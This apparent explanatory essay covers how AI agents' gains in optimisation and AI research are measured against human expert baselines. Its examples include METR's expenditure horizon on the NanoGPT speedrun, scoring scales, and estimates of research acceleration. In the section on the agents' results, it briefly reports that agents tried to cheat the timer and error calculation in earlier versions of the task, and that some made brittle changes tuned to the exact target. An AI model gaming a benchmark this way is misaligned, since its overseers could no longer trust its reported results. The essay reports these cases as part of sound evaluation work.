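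The agents' time is much better known. Twenty runs took a total of about 10 hours for Polaris, 23 for MedSAM and 27 for Cellpose, and the researchers could spread them over eight GPUs. The agents work quickly, but we can't tell from these data how many expert hours they replace. To test this directly, researchers could give the tools' developers the same validation images and two days to tune their code for those images.

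The study still supports the conclusion that specialists' production code can leave room for improvement on a particular dataset. One of the tools has since adopted functions that an agent wrote.

### How to use a leaderboard entry properly

Leaderboards have strengths that a small expert study can't match. The 75 contests in MLE-bench offered $1.9 million in prizes, an average of about $26,000 each, and attracted far more people than any researcher could hire. Competitors can use familiar tools and keep working until they run out of ideas. Some contests, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, have enough records for researchers to estimate the work involved.

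A valid top score is also proof that the score is achievable. If a program finishes far below it under the same restrictions, the program has missed something, however long the human solution took to develop. The difficulty is that most entries did not follow the same restrictions. Researchers can deal with this by rebuilding an entry inside the program's search space and scoring it again:

1. Choose an entry with public code and no known leaks. The MLE-bench board lists source code for only three of its top ten entries, and one of those three uses leaked labels.
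2. Replace its language model with the one the program had to use. Remove any tools, libraries, stored answers or outside knowledge that the program could not have used.
3. Apply the same limits on computation per question.
4. Run the rebuilt entry, the starting agent and the program's agent several times on the same new questions.

VeRO's Knight agent is nearly a worked example, because it combines ideas from the GAIA leaderboard with the small model the automated optimisers had to use. If the optimisers' search space allowed everything in Knight, the best optimiser configuration achieved about half of the improvement known to be possible (a lift of 0.19 out of 0.37).

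A rebuilt entry can also score badly, which is harder to interpret. Its makers may have written long prompts that suit a large model but confuse a small one. Researchers could adapt the entry to the new model using a fixed number of evaluations, and report its scores before and after. If it still scores badly, this design doesn't transfer well, but another human design might.

The hours spent on the original entry are still unknown, so researchers should list the entry as a reference system, separately from the scores of experts who worked within the budget.

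## Estimating human cost from the NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers can sometimes estimate afterwards how many hours went into a leaderboard entry. METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a model-training contest, in *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026). It estimated the cost of human progress in the contest, then checked how much progress AI agents made for the same money.

### A contest that keeps every step

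Contestants train a model until its average prediction error on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Every run is timed on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. They may change the rest of the training recipe, including the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and the low-level GPU code. Training took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. By April 2026, after 82 records, it took less than a minute and a half.

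Two machines of the same type can differ in run time by more than the gain from a typical record. Contestants therefore rerun the current record on their own hardware, and only the improvement over that rerun counts. One contestant reran a record with an official time of 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. Their new version took 86.22 seconds on the same hardware, so the official time fell by 0.52 seconds.

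The speedrun keeps the code, timing logs and discussion for every record, so researchers can trace how much each idea contributed and where it came from. An earlier METR note did this for the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work for 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention (Muon, a learning algorithm that AI companies later used to train much larger models), compared with about a third of the later records.

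The code for each record can also serve as a starting point for an agent. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks, each of which gives an agent the previous record's code and tests whether it can reproduce the next improvement. Researchers can instead start an agent from a recent record and compare its progress with what people achieved from the same code.

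### The expenditure horizon

METR's measure needs two curves. Let $s_H(x)$ be the improvement that people achieve by spending $x$, and $s_A(x)$ the improvement that an agent achieves by spending the same amount. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people:

$$h = \sup\{x \geq 0 : s_A(x) \geq s_H(x)\}$$

The curves can cross at a positive budget only if the agent leads at first and then slows down more than people do. METR reads earlier results on PaperBench and on RE-Bench, its own set of machine learning research tasks, as showing this pattern, with agents ahead at small budgets and humans ahead at large ones. Its explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly run out of them, while people can keep finding more. This would also explain why running an agent twice does not double the gain, since the second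 run mostly looks for improvements that the first has already found.

In an invented example, people achieve a 1% speedup for every $2,500 spent, and the agent's percentage speedup is 0.02 times the square root of the dollars spent.

| Spending | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.04% | 0.20% |
| $625 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| $2,500 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| $10,000 | 4.00% | 2.00% |

The expenditure horizon is $2,500, but a sensible team would stop paying for the agent much earlier. After $625, the next dollar buys more progress from people. By then the agent has delivered a 0.5% speedup that would have cost $1,250 in human work, so it has saved $625. METR calls this the *cost saving*:

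$$\max_{x \geq 0}\,\big\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x\big\}$$

The cost saving is closer to what the agent is worth to an employer. METR reports the horizon instead because it is easier to explain and estimate.

The horizon stops working once agents' returns no longer fall faster than people's. An agent that gained 1% for every $2,000 would lead at every budget, so the curves would never cross. The measure becomes unreliable before that point, because a small error in either curve can move the crossing a long way when their slopes are similar.

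A later METR note on measuring agents suggests an alternative that still works, which is to divide what people must spend to reach a given score by what the agent must spend. For the agent that gains 1% per $2,000, the ratio is 1.25. TasteVal's compute multiplier applies the same idea to GPU hours.

### What a 1% speedup costs in human work

METR interviewed two contributors who together held 25 of the 82 records and asked for details of six. The last column shows the reported hours divided by the speedup.

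| Record | Speedup | Hours, with the contributor's range | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

Failed ideas took up most of the time. Record 58 took about three days of trying roughly 30 ideas, most of which did not work. For record 34, the contributor spent 20 hours examining the validation text and the model's behaviour before finding anything worth testing. These times are estimates from memory. The time spent per 1% improvement varies more than tenfold between records.

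For the other records, METR used Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. The model read each record's code changes, discussion and logs, then estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed for the research, coding and experiments. METR warned the model in the prompt that a finished solution makes the work look easier than it was. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% speedup.

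Those estimates still seem too low. For the six records in the table, the judge's estimates totaled about 90 hours and the contributors' totaled 142. METR therefore multiplied all the judge's estimates by 142/90, or 1.58, which raised the average to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

METR's totals give the same price. METR estimates that all the human work up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000. The first $50,000 went to the early records, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques and a 1% speedup cost only about $200. The other $200,000 of work cut training time by 57%, equivalent to 84 successive cuts of 1% ($0.99^{84} \approx 0.43$) at about $2,400 each. This checks only the arithmetic, because the totals depend on the same corrected estimates.

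The correction factor is uncertain because it is based on six records. METR's 95% interval is 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to roughly $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The judge can also be badly wrong about a single record. It estimated about 7 hours for record 46, but the contributor reported 40, much of it spent reading papers and running experiments that left little trace in the code.

METR expected further improvements to become more expensive as the easy ones ran out. A standard model of research expresses this as

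$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

where $A$ is efficiency, $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ measures how quickly progress gets harder. Between training times of 3 minutes and 1.5 minutes, efficiency doubled but the estimated cost of a 1% speedup stayed about the same. That implies $2^{\beta} \approx 1$, so $\beta$ is close to zero.

The evidence for a constant cost is weak, as METR acknowledges. The judge's estimates were unrelated to the size of the speedup or to how late the record came. METR takes this as a sign that the judge was not simply inferring effort from results, but random guesses around 13 hours would also have produced a flat trend. The two contributors thought the cost had stayed stable, which is some independent support.

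### The work that the estimate leaves out

The speedrun's history leaves out people who tried to set a record and never succeeded. METR is somewhat reassured that the top 10 of 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup, since this suggests that casual participants matter little. However, all 38 set at least one record, so the figure doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

This accounting also leaves out the time spent on research done elsewhere. By the judge's estimates, an imported technique takes about two hours of work per 1% speedup, and an invented one takes about eight times as long. Part of the difference is that someone else had already done the work of developing the imported technique.

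Background thinking could be the largest omission. The contributor with 18 records reported about 500 hours of it, although METR mentions only "several days" in its main text. That adds about 28 hours per record, which would more than double the 24-hour average for the six records. If other contributors did as much, a 1% speedup would cost around $5,000.

These omissions all lower the estimate of human cost. The hourly rate could be too high or too low. METR based it on a $300,000 salary for a junior AI researcher, but contestants were not hired at that rate and may be more or less skilled than a junior researcher.

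The human cost estimate also excludes GPU time, whereas the agents' costs include it. This probably matters little, because each of the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, some of it paid by a sponsor. One of them told METR that ideas rather than compute limited their progress.

### What the agents achieved

By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI system alongside a person. Their makers did not disclose the computing costs, the failed attempts or how much the person had guided the work, so these records are of little use for a cost comparison. The size of a contribution can also be ambiguous. *Aster* (2026), a paper about one of the four systems, reports a speedup of 1.6%, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reproduces a list of records in which the matching entry is a gain of 0.5%, from 92.1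 to 91.68 seconds. Other contestants had made the code faster by then, which may have removed some of the benefit.

METR ran six models itself, one run each, starting from record 78 (March 2026), which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model fees and GPU time over five days. The software encouraged agents to continue, because they often declare themselves finished early. It also protected the timer and the error calculation, and checked that agents had not supplied a model trained in advance. METR added these protections after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

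METR had earlier started agents from a record set in November 2024, but the agents seemed to remember improvements that people had made since. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs as evidence and started agents from record 78 instead. None of the models could name later records when asked. However, record 78 already included at least one AI-generated improvement, so there may have been fewer easy gains left for another agent to find.

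All six runs appeared to make progress. METR then re-validated the results by running each claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so both models had a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon and a real speedup of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%.

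These gains equal those of one or two typical human records. The contest's next four records, all set by April 2026, cut the official time from 85.56 to 81.18 seconds, or 5.1%.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the main changes by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of them. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster method of loading training data, which the agent found by measuring how long each part of a training step took. The maintainer would have rejected other changes as brittle. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target, a trick tuned to that exact target. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, largely combinations of the same few settings.

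About 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and about 50% of GPT-5.5's was acceptable. If only that share were counted at every point on the curves, the horizons would fall to at most about $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5.

METR thinks its setup was inefficient, because agents always had 32 GPUs available and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A better harness could reach the same speedups for less money, but METR doubts it would produce larger ones. *Prime Agent* (2026) gives some support for this doubt, since the choice of harness had little effect on final records compared with the noise in another version of the speedrun.

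Having only one run per model is a bigger weakness. METR's error bands cover noise in timing the agent's solutions, but not the chance that the agent would find different ideas in a second run. The difference between $2,300 and $3,300 is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is the better optimiser.

### How much depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons using a much lower and a much higher price for human progress. Dividing each horizon by its assumed price gives the speedup at which the two curves cross.

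| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup at crossing | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Raising the human price tenfold multiplies the horizon for Opus 4.8 by 120. Almost all of the extra speedup comes between the first two rows. At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake the agent almost immediately, before it has found its main improvements.

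The agents' curves are nearly flat above $2,500, so the horizon is roughly their final speedup multiplied by the price METR assumes. The $14,400 figure is higher than the $10,000 limit METR gives for a single run, so it seems to rely on extending the curve.

METR argues that the speedup at the crossing should be more stable than the dollar figure. This holds if the $2,500 price is too low, which seems the more likely mistake given the omissions, but not if it is much too high.

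The dollar horizons are therefore too uncertain to take literally, but the comparison at the full budget is more robust. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% for roughly $10,000, so people would gain more for the same money if a 1% speedup costs them less than about $6,700. Even the $5,000 estimate, which includes background thinking, is below that. The finding that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress doesn't depend on what human work costs.

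All these results are for agents working alone. METR suggests that a person working with an agent could outperform either one alone, but it has no curve for that combination on the speedrun.

### Newer models and a much faster record

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the newest models that METR tested, and several stronger ones have appeared since. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs of 18 models, including some of these newer ones. It uses a separate track of the contest, where the aim is to reach the target error in fewer training steps, however long each step takes. The starting code needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap four of the models closed.

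| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

The 24-hour column is the fairer comparison, and it shows Fable 5 closing about two and a half times as much of the gap as Opus 4.8. METR would probably find longer horizons for the newer models. However, the table uses each model's best run, which favours models that had more attempts. Prime Intellect doesn't estimate what the human record cost, so its results can't give an expenditure horizon. In earlier runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

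The main contest has also changed since METR's study. METR chose the speedrun partly because its progress was regular, with no record since early 2025 having cut the time by more than about 8%. A later record cut the time by 41%, from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds, and in October 2026 Brunborg reported a further cut to 6.7 seconds. Brunborg's method uses the machine's idle processors to build a table of which words tend to follow which phrases in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

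At METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%, that improvement from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds should have taken about $440,000 of human work, or more than a year of full-time work. A constant price described many small improvements to similar code reasonably well, but it can't be used to predict the cost of an idea like this one. Anyone who repeats METR's comparison from a later record will need a new estimate of the human curve, and two such large jumps in a row would make that curve much harder to estimate.

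## What a human score under fixed limits can and cannot show

An expert baseline shows that a level of performance is achievable, but it can't show that nobody will do better. For example, the best training time in the NanoGPT speedrun was 39.9 seconds until Brunborg cut it to 6.7. Expert developers' scores are therefore a lower bound on what is achievable, although Ursekar and colleagues expected them to provide an upper bound for judging optimisers.

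### The expert's result and three higher ones

Let an agent's *true score* be its average over an unlimited supply of questions like those in the test. Then

$$E \;\leq\; V_{\text{budget}} \;\leq\; V_{\text{space}} \;\leq\; V_{\text{free}}$$

- $E$ is the average true score of the agents that experts submit under the protocol.
- $V_{\text{budget}}$ is the highest average that any way of working could achieve under the same protocol, without knowing the best solution in advance.
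- $V_{\text{space}}$ is the true score of the best agent in the search space, whatever it costs to find.
- $V_{\text{free}}$ is the best true score with no restrictions, so it allows a stronger language model, extra tools or more computation per question.

$V_{\text{budget}}$ is the highest score among ways of working that include the experts' own, so $E$ can't exceed it. An average over several agents can't exceed the score of the best agent in the space. Removing restrictions can't lower the highest score, because every existing option remains available.

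The condition about advance knowledge is necessary. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, which describes an agent that manages research ideas, express the goal of research under a budget as

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} \; \max_{1 \leq i \leq n} f(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i) \leq N$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the ideas tried, $f(x_i)$ is the score of an idea once implemented, $N$ is the budget, and $c(x_i)$ is the amount of the budget needed to implement and test the idea. Taken literally, the maximum is the score of the best idea that fits within $N$, because someone who already knew that idea would try only that one. The budget would then hardly matter. Real optimisers use most of their budget to find out which ideas are good, so the score they could reach depends on what they know at the start. Nobody can calculate $V_{\text{budget}}$ for a task like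 harness editing.

An expert's score is only a lower bound on what people can do. Another expert might have scored higher, or the same one might have had a better idea on another day.

The expert score works as a ceiling only if every optimiser being compared is weaker than the experts. That was safe to assume for GPT-4, which achieved less than a quarter of the best expert's improvement in TasteVal, but it no longer is, because Claude Opus 5.5 finished ahead of the experts there. Once a program passes the expert score, its score becomes the best known lower bound on the achievable improvement.

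### Where a leaderboard score fits

| Score | Best average within the budget | Best in the search space | Best with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average under the protocol | Lower bound | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| Program's average under the protocol | Lower bound | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| Leaderboard entry rebuilt inside the search space | No bound | Lower bound | Lower bound |
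| Original leaderboard entry | No bound | No bound | Lower bound |

An original entry may run on a stronger model and so score higher than anything in the search space, or it may score lower than the experts if its makers put little work into it. Rebuilding the entry with the permitted model and tools, much as Knight's makers did for GAIA, shows that the search space contains an agent at least as good as the rebuilt one, but not that anyone could find such an agent within the budget.

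These comparisons require every agent to answer the same test questions, and they hold only for true scores, not measured scores, which are partly luck. If one expert's agent scores 0.60 on 115 questions, the standard error is 0.046, and we can be 95% confident only that its true score is above about 0.52. If 0.60 was the highest score among eight experts, that lower bound falls to about 0.49, because the highest of eight scores is more likely to be lucky.

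An upper bound on performance has to come from something other than a human score. For example, accuracy can't exceed 100%, and for some mathematical problems a solver can prove that no better solution exists.

### Scales that treat the human score differently

The two readings of a human score lead to different scoring scales. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-BENCH*, tested 19 language models on 20 machine learning tasks from Kaggle and 10 hard combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They label the human solution "Upper Bound" and describe it as "the functional ceiling of task performance". Their score is

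$$\frac{M_{\text{current}} - M_{\text{initial}}}{M_{\text{expert}} - M_{\text{initial}}}$$

where $M$ is the task's own measure, such as accuracy or error. The starting solution gets 0 and the expert solution gets 1. If the starting error is 0.40 and the expert's is 0.20, a model that reaches 0.25 gets 0.75. A model that reached 0.15 would get 1.25, because nothing in the formula stops at 1. So the formula leaves room for a program to beat the experts, although the label implies that it can't.

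The best average was 0.65 on the machine learning tasks and about 0.79 on the combinatorial problems. These results come from old models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, so they are poor evidence of a ceiling.

The human references also come from different kinds of sources. For the Kaggle tasks, Li and colleagues use gold-medal solutions, whose makers worked under no common limits, while the models' code ran on four processor cores. A score of 0.65 might be close to the best possible on that hardware, or far below it. The agents also got their feedback from the held-out test data, so their scores may partly reflect luck in which solutions were selected. For the combinatorial problems, the "human" result comes from standard algorithms such as simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck. Li and colleagues distinguish these results from the true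 optima that industrial solvers find, and a solver's proven optimum would have been an upper bound.

AutoLab, the benchmark that Choi and colleagues use, has tasks such as speeding up a sorting routine. A solution that matches the reference scores 0.5, and a better one scores more. This scale suits current models better because it gives them extra credit for beating the reference. AIM averaged 67.0% on the system optimisation tasks and 55.8% on longer tasks in model development and GPU programming.

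An agent can average above 0.5 without beating the reference on every task. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.67. That average also doesn't mean that the agent's solutions were a third better than the reference, since that depends on how the scale converts speed into points.

The choice of scale matters. Suppose an agent first scores 0.30, experts raise its score to 0.60 and a program raises it to 0.75.

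| Scale | Experts | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Share of the expert's improvement (OPT-BENCH) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Share of the possible improvement up to 100% | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Share of experts beaten, if none reached 0.75 | – | 100% |

If the program later reached 0.95, the share of experts beaten would still be 100%, so that scale can't measure progress beyond the best expert's score. Researchers should publish the raw scores alongside whichever scale they choose.

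### What four common claims need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The program beats these experts on this task | One protocol for both sides, new test questions and a difference larger than chance |
| The program is cheaper | The full cost to each side of reaching the same score |
| The program has reached human level at improving AI | Many kinds of task, and experts who represent a stated population |
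| The program will speed up AI research | Measurements of research as a whole |

A study like the one outlined for VeRO's retail agent could show that an optimiser beat these experts on this task. That result might not hold for a different version of the same agent. On GAIA, the optimisers in *HarnessOpt-Bench* gained far less from a good starting agent than from an empty stub, and experts might do much better with the good one.

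**Being cheaper.** A low price per attempt isn't enough, because the cheap attempt may produce a worse agent. In TasteVal, an expert attempt cost $9,123 and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. Suppose an expert always reaches some target score and each program run reaches it with probability $p$. The program then needs $1/p$ runs on average, so it is cheaper if

$$\frac{282}{p} < 9{,}123, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.031$$

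At these prices the program could fail 96% of the time and still cost less, assuming that recognising the successful run costs nothing. If an engineer has to inspect each result for an hour at $119, the program needs a success rate above about 4.4% to cost less.

**Reaching human level.** This claim covers tasks that nobody tested, so the number and choice of tasks matter more than the precision of each result. Suppose researchers draw $n$ tasks at random from all the work involved in improving AI, and the program beats the experts on every one. With 95% confidence, the share of such tasks on which it would win is at least

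$$0.05^{1/n}$$

After a win on every task, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the win rate is 55% for five tasks, 69% for eight and 86% for 20. A perfect record on five tasks is therefore compatible with losing on almost half of the others. These bounds also assume that the tasks are a random sample, but researchers choose benchmark tasks that a computer can score quickly.

A single label such as "human level" also can't describe a program that is much better at some parts of the job than at others, as OpenAI's agents appear to be. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

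### The objection that limits handicap people

People may do their best work over months and in teams, so a test that lasts 16 or 40 hours could underestimate what they can do. On PaperBench, for example, human experts trailed o1 at first and overtook it after about a day. A researcher who has worked on one system for a year knows which failures matter and whom to ask about them, and colleagues can point out a bad plan before anyone spends money on it.

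METR's description of its baselines supports part of this objection. The people it hires are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge of the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code could be much faster.

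Short limits can handicap programs too. In Prime Intellect's runs on the speedrun, Claude Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap to the human record in nine days as in one. With more money, a program's owner could also run more copies of it. Lengthening a test would therefore raise both the human's score and the program's, and it isn't obvious which would rise more.

A time limit on the experts makes a program's win less secure than a win by the experts. If the experts win with 16 hours each, giving them three months shouldn't reverse the result as long as the program's budget stays the same, because they could still submit their 16-hour version. But experts who lose after 16 hours might have overtaken the program in the second week. The time limit is therefore a good reason to doubt general claims that programs surpass people, but not to doubt a result in which people come out ahead.

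A company with a two-day job also doesn't need to know what a team could do in a year. For longer work, organisers could repeat the comparison at several budgets and see whether the gap narrows. The results are useful only within the range tested, because one unusual idea can change the outcome, as Brunborg's did.

Testing people over months would answer more of the question, but few organisations could afford it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. The "upper bound" in the essay's title is a limit on what an AI system can do, which researchers try to establish by finding tasks it fails. At TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour, wages would come to only about $380,000, so the essay's estimate must include much higher pay or large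 extra costs. If each task took three months, or roughly 500 hours, the same number of attempts would take 50,000 hours and cost about $6 million in wages at TasteVal's rate.

### From test scores to faster research

METR's November 2026 reports show that good test results fall well short of measuring research speed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

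Models do less well on tasks that require judgement and offer no quick check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

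The difference probably comes partly from training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers, so it is easiest to apply where a computer can check success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Editing a harness to raise a test score is also easy to check, so a program that beats experts at it has succeeded at a kind of task that suits current models, and its win would be poor evidence of how well it could choose a research direction.

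Scores on well-defined tasks may overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the projection method or from differences in how tasks were timed. If company staff estimate how long a task would take a colleague who knows the project, their estimate will be shorter than the time METR's contractors would need for the same task.

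Expert baselines do not provide the evidence METR needed to assess whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks at the company. Its evidence included training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores for internal models and staff interviews, according to the passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

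Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, which is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

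A company can speed up by buying more computers or hiring more people, so a faster pace alone doesn't show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that attribution properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

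Other companies have to combine several measures too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers inputs (such as spending on agents), the research process, and outputs (such as experiments and benchmark progress). *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report in the series, warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures of activity, because research has many bottlenecks.

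Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a way to estimate how much these bottlenecks matter. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the Anthropic assessment or see its redacted parts. The argument starts from the doubled pace and works backwards:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the overall pace. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
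2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour. A factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is that researchers now need to be about ten times as fast.

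Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits the estimate surprisingly well. This support is weak because people are bad at judging such speed-ups. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and calibrated answers are hard to get.

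The same model can be used to predict the speed of overall progress from a human comparison. In METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. If that held for all research work, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of $\sqrt{1.8} \approx 1.34$. Cotra's assumptions imply that algorithms supply between half and two thirds of overall progress, so overall progress would speed up by only 17% to 23%, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.
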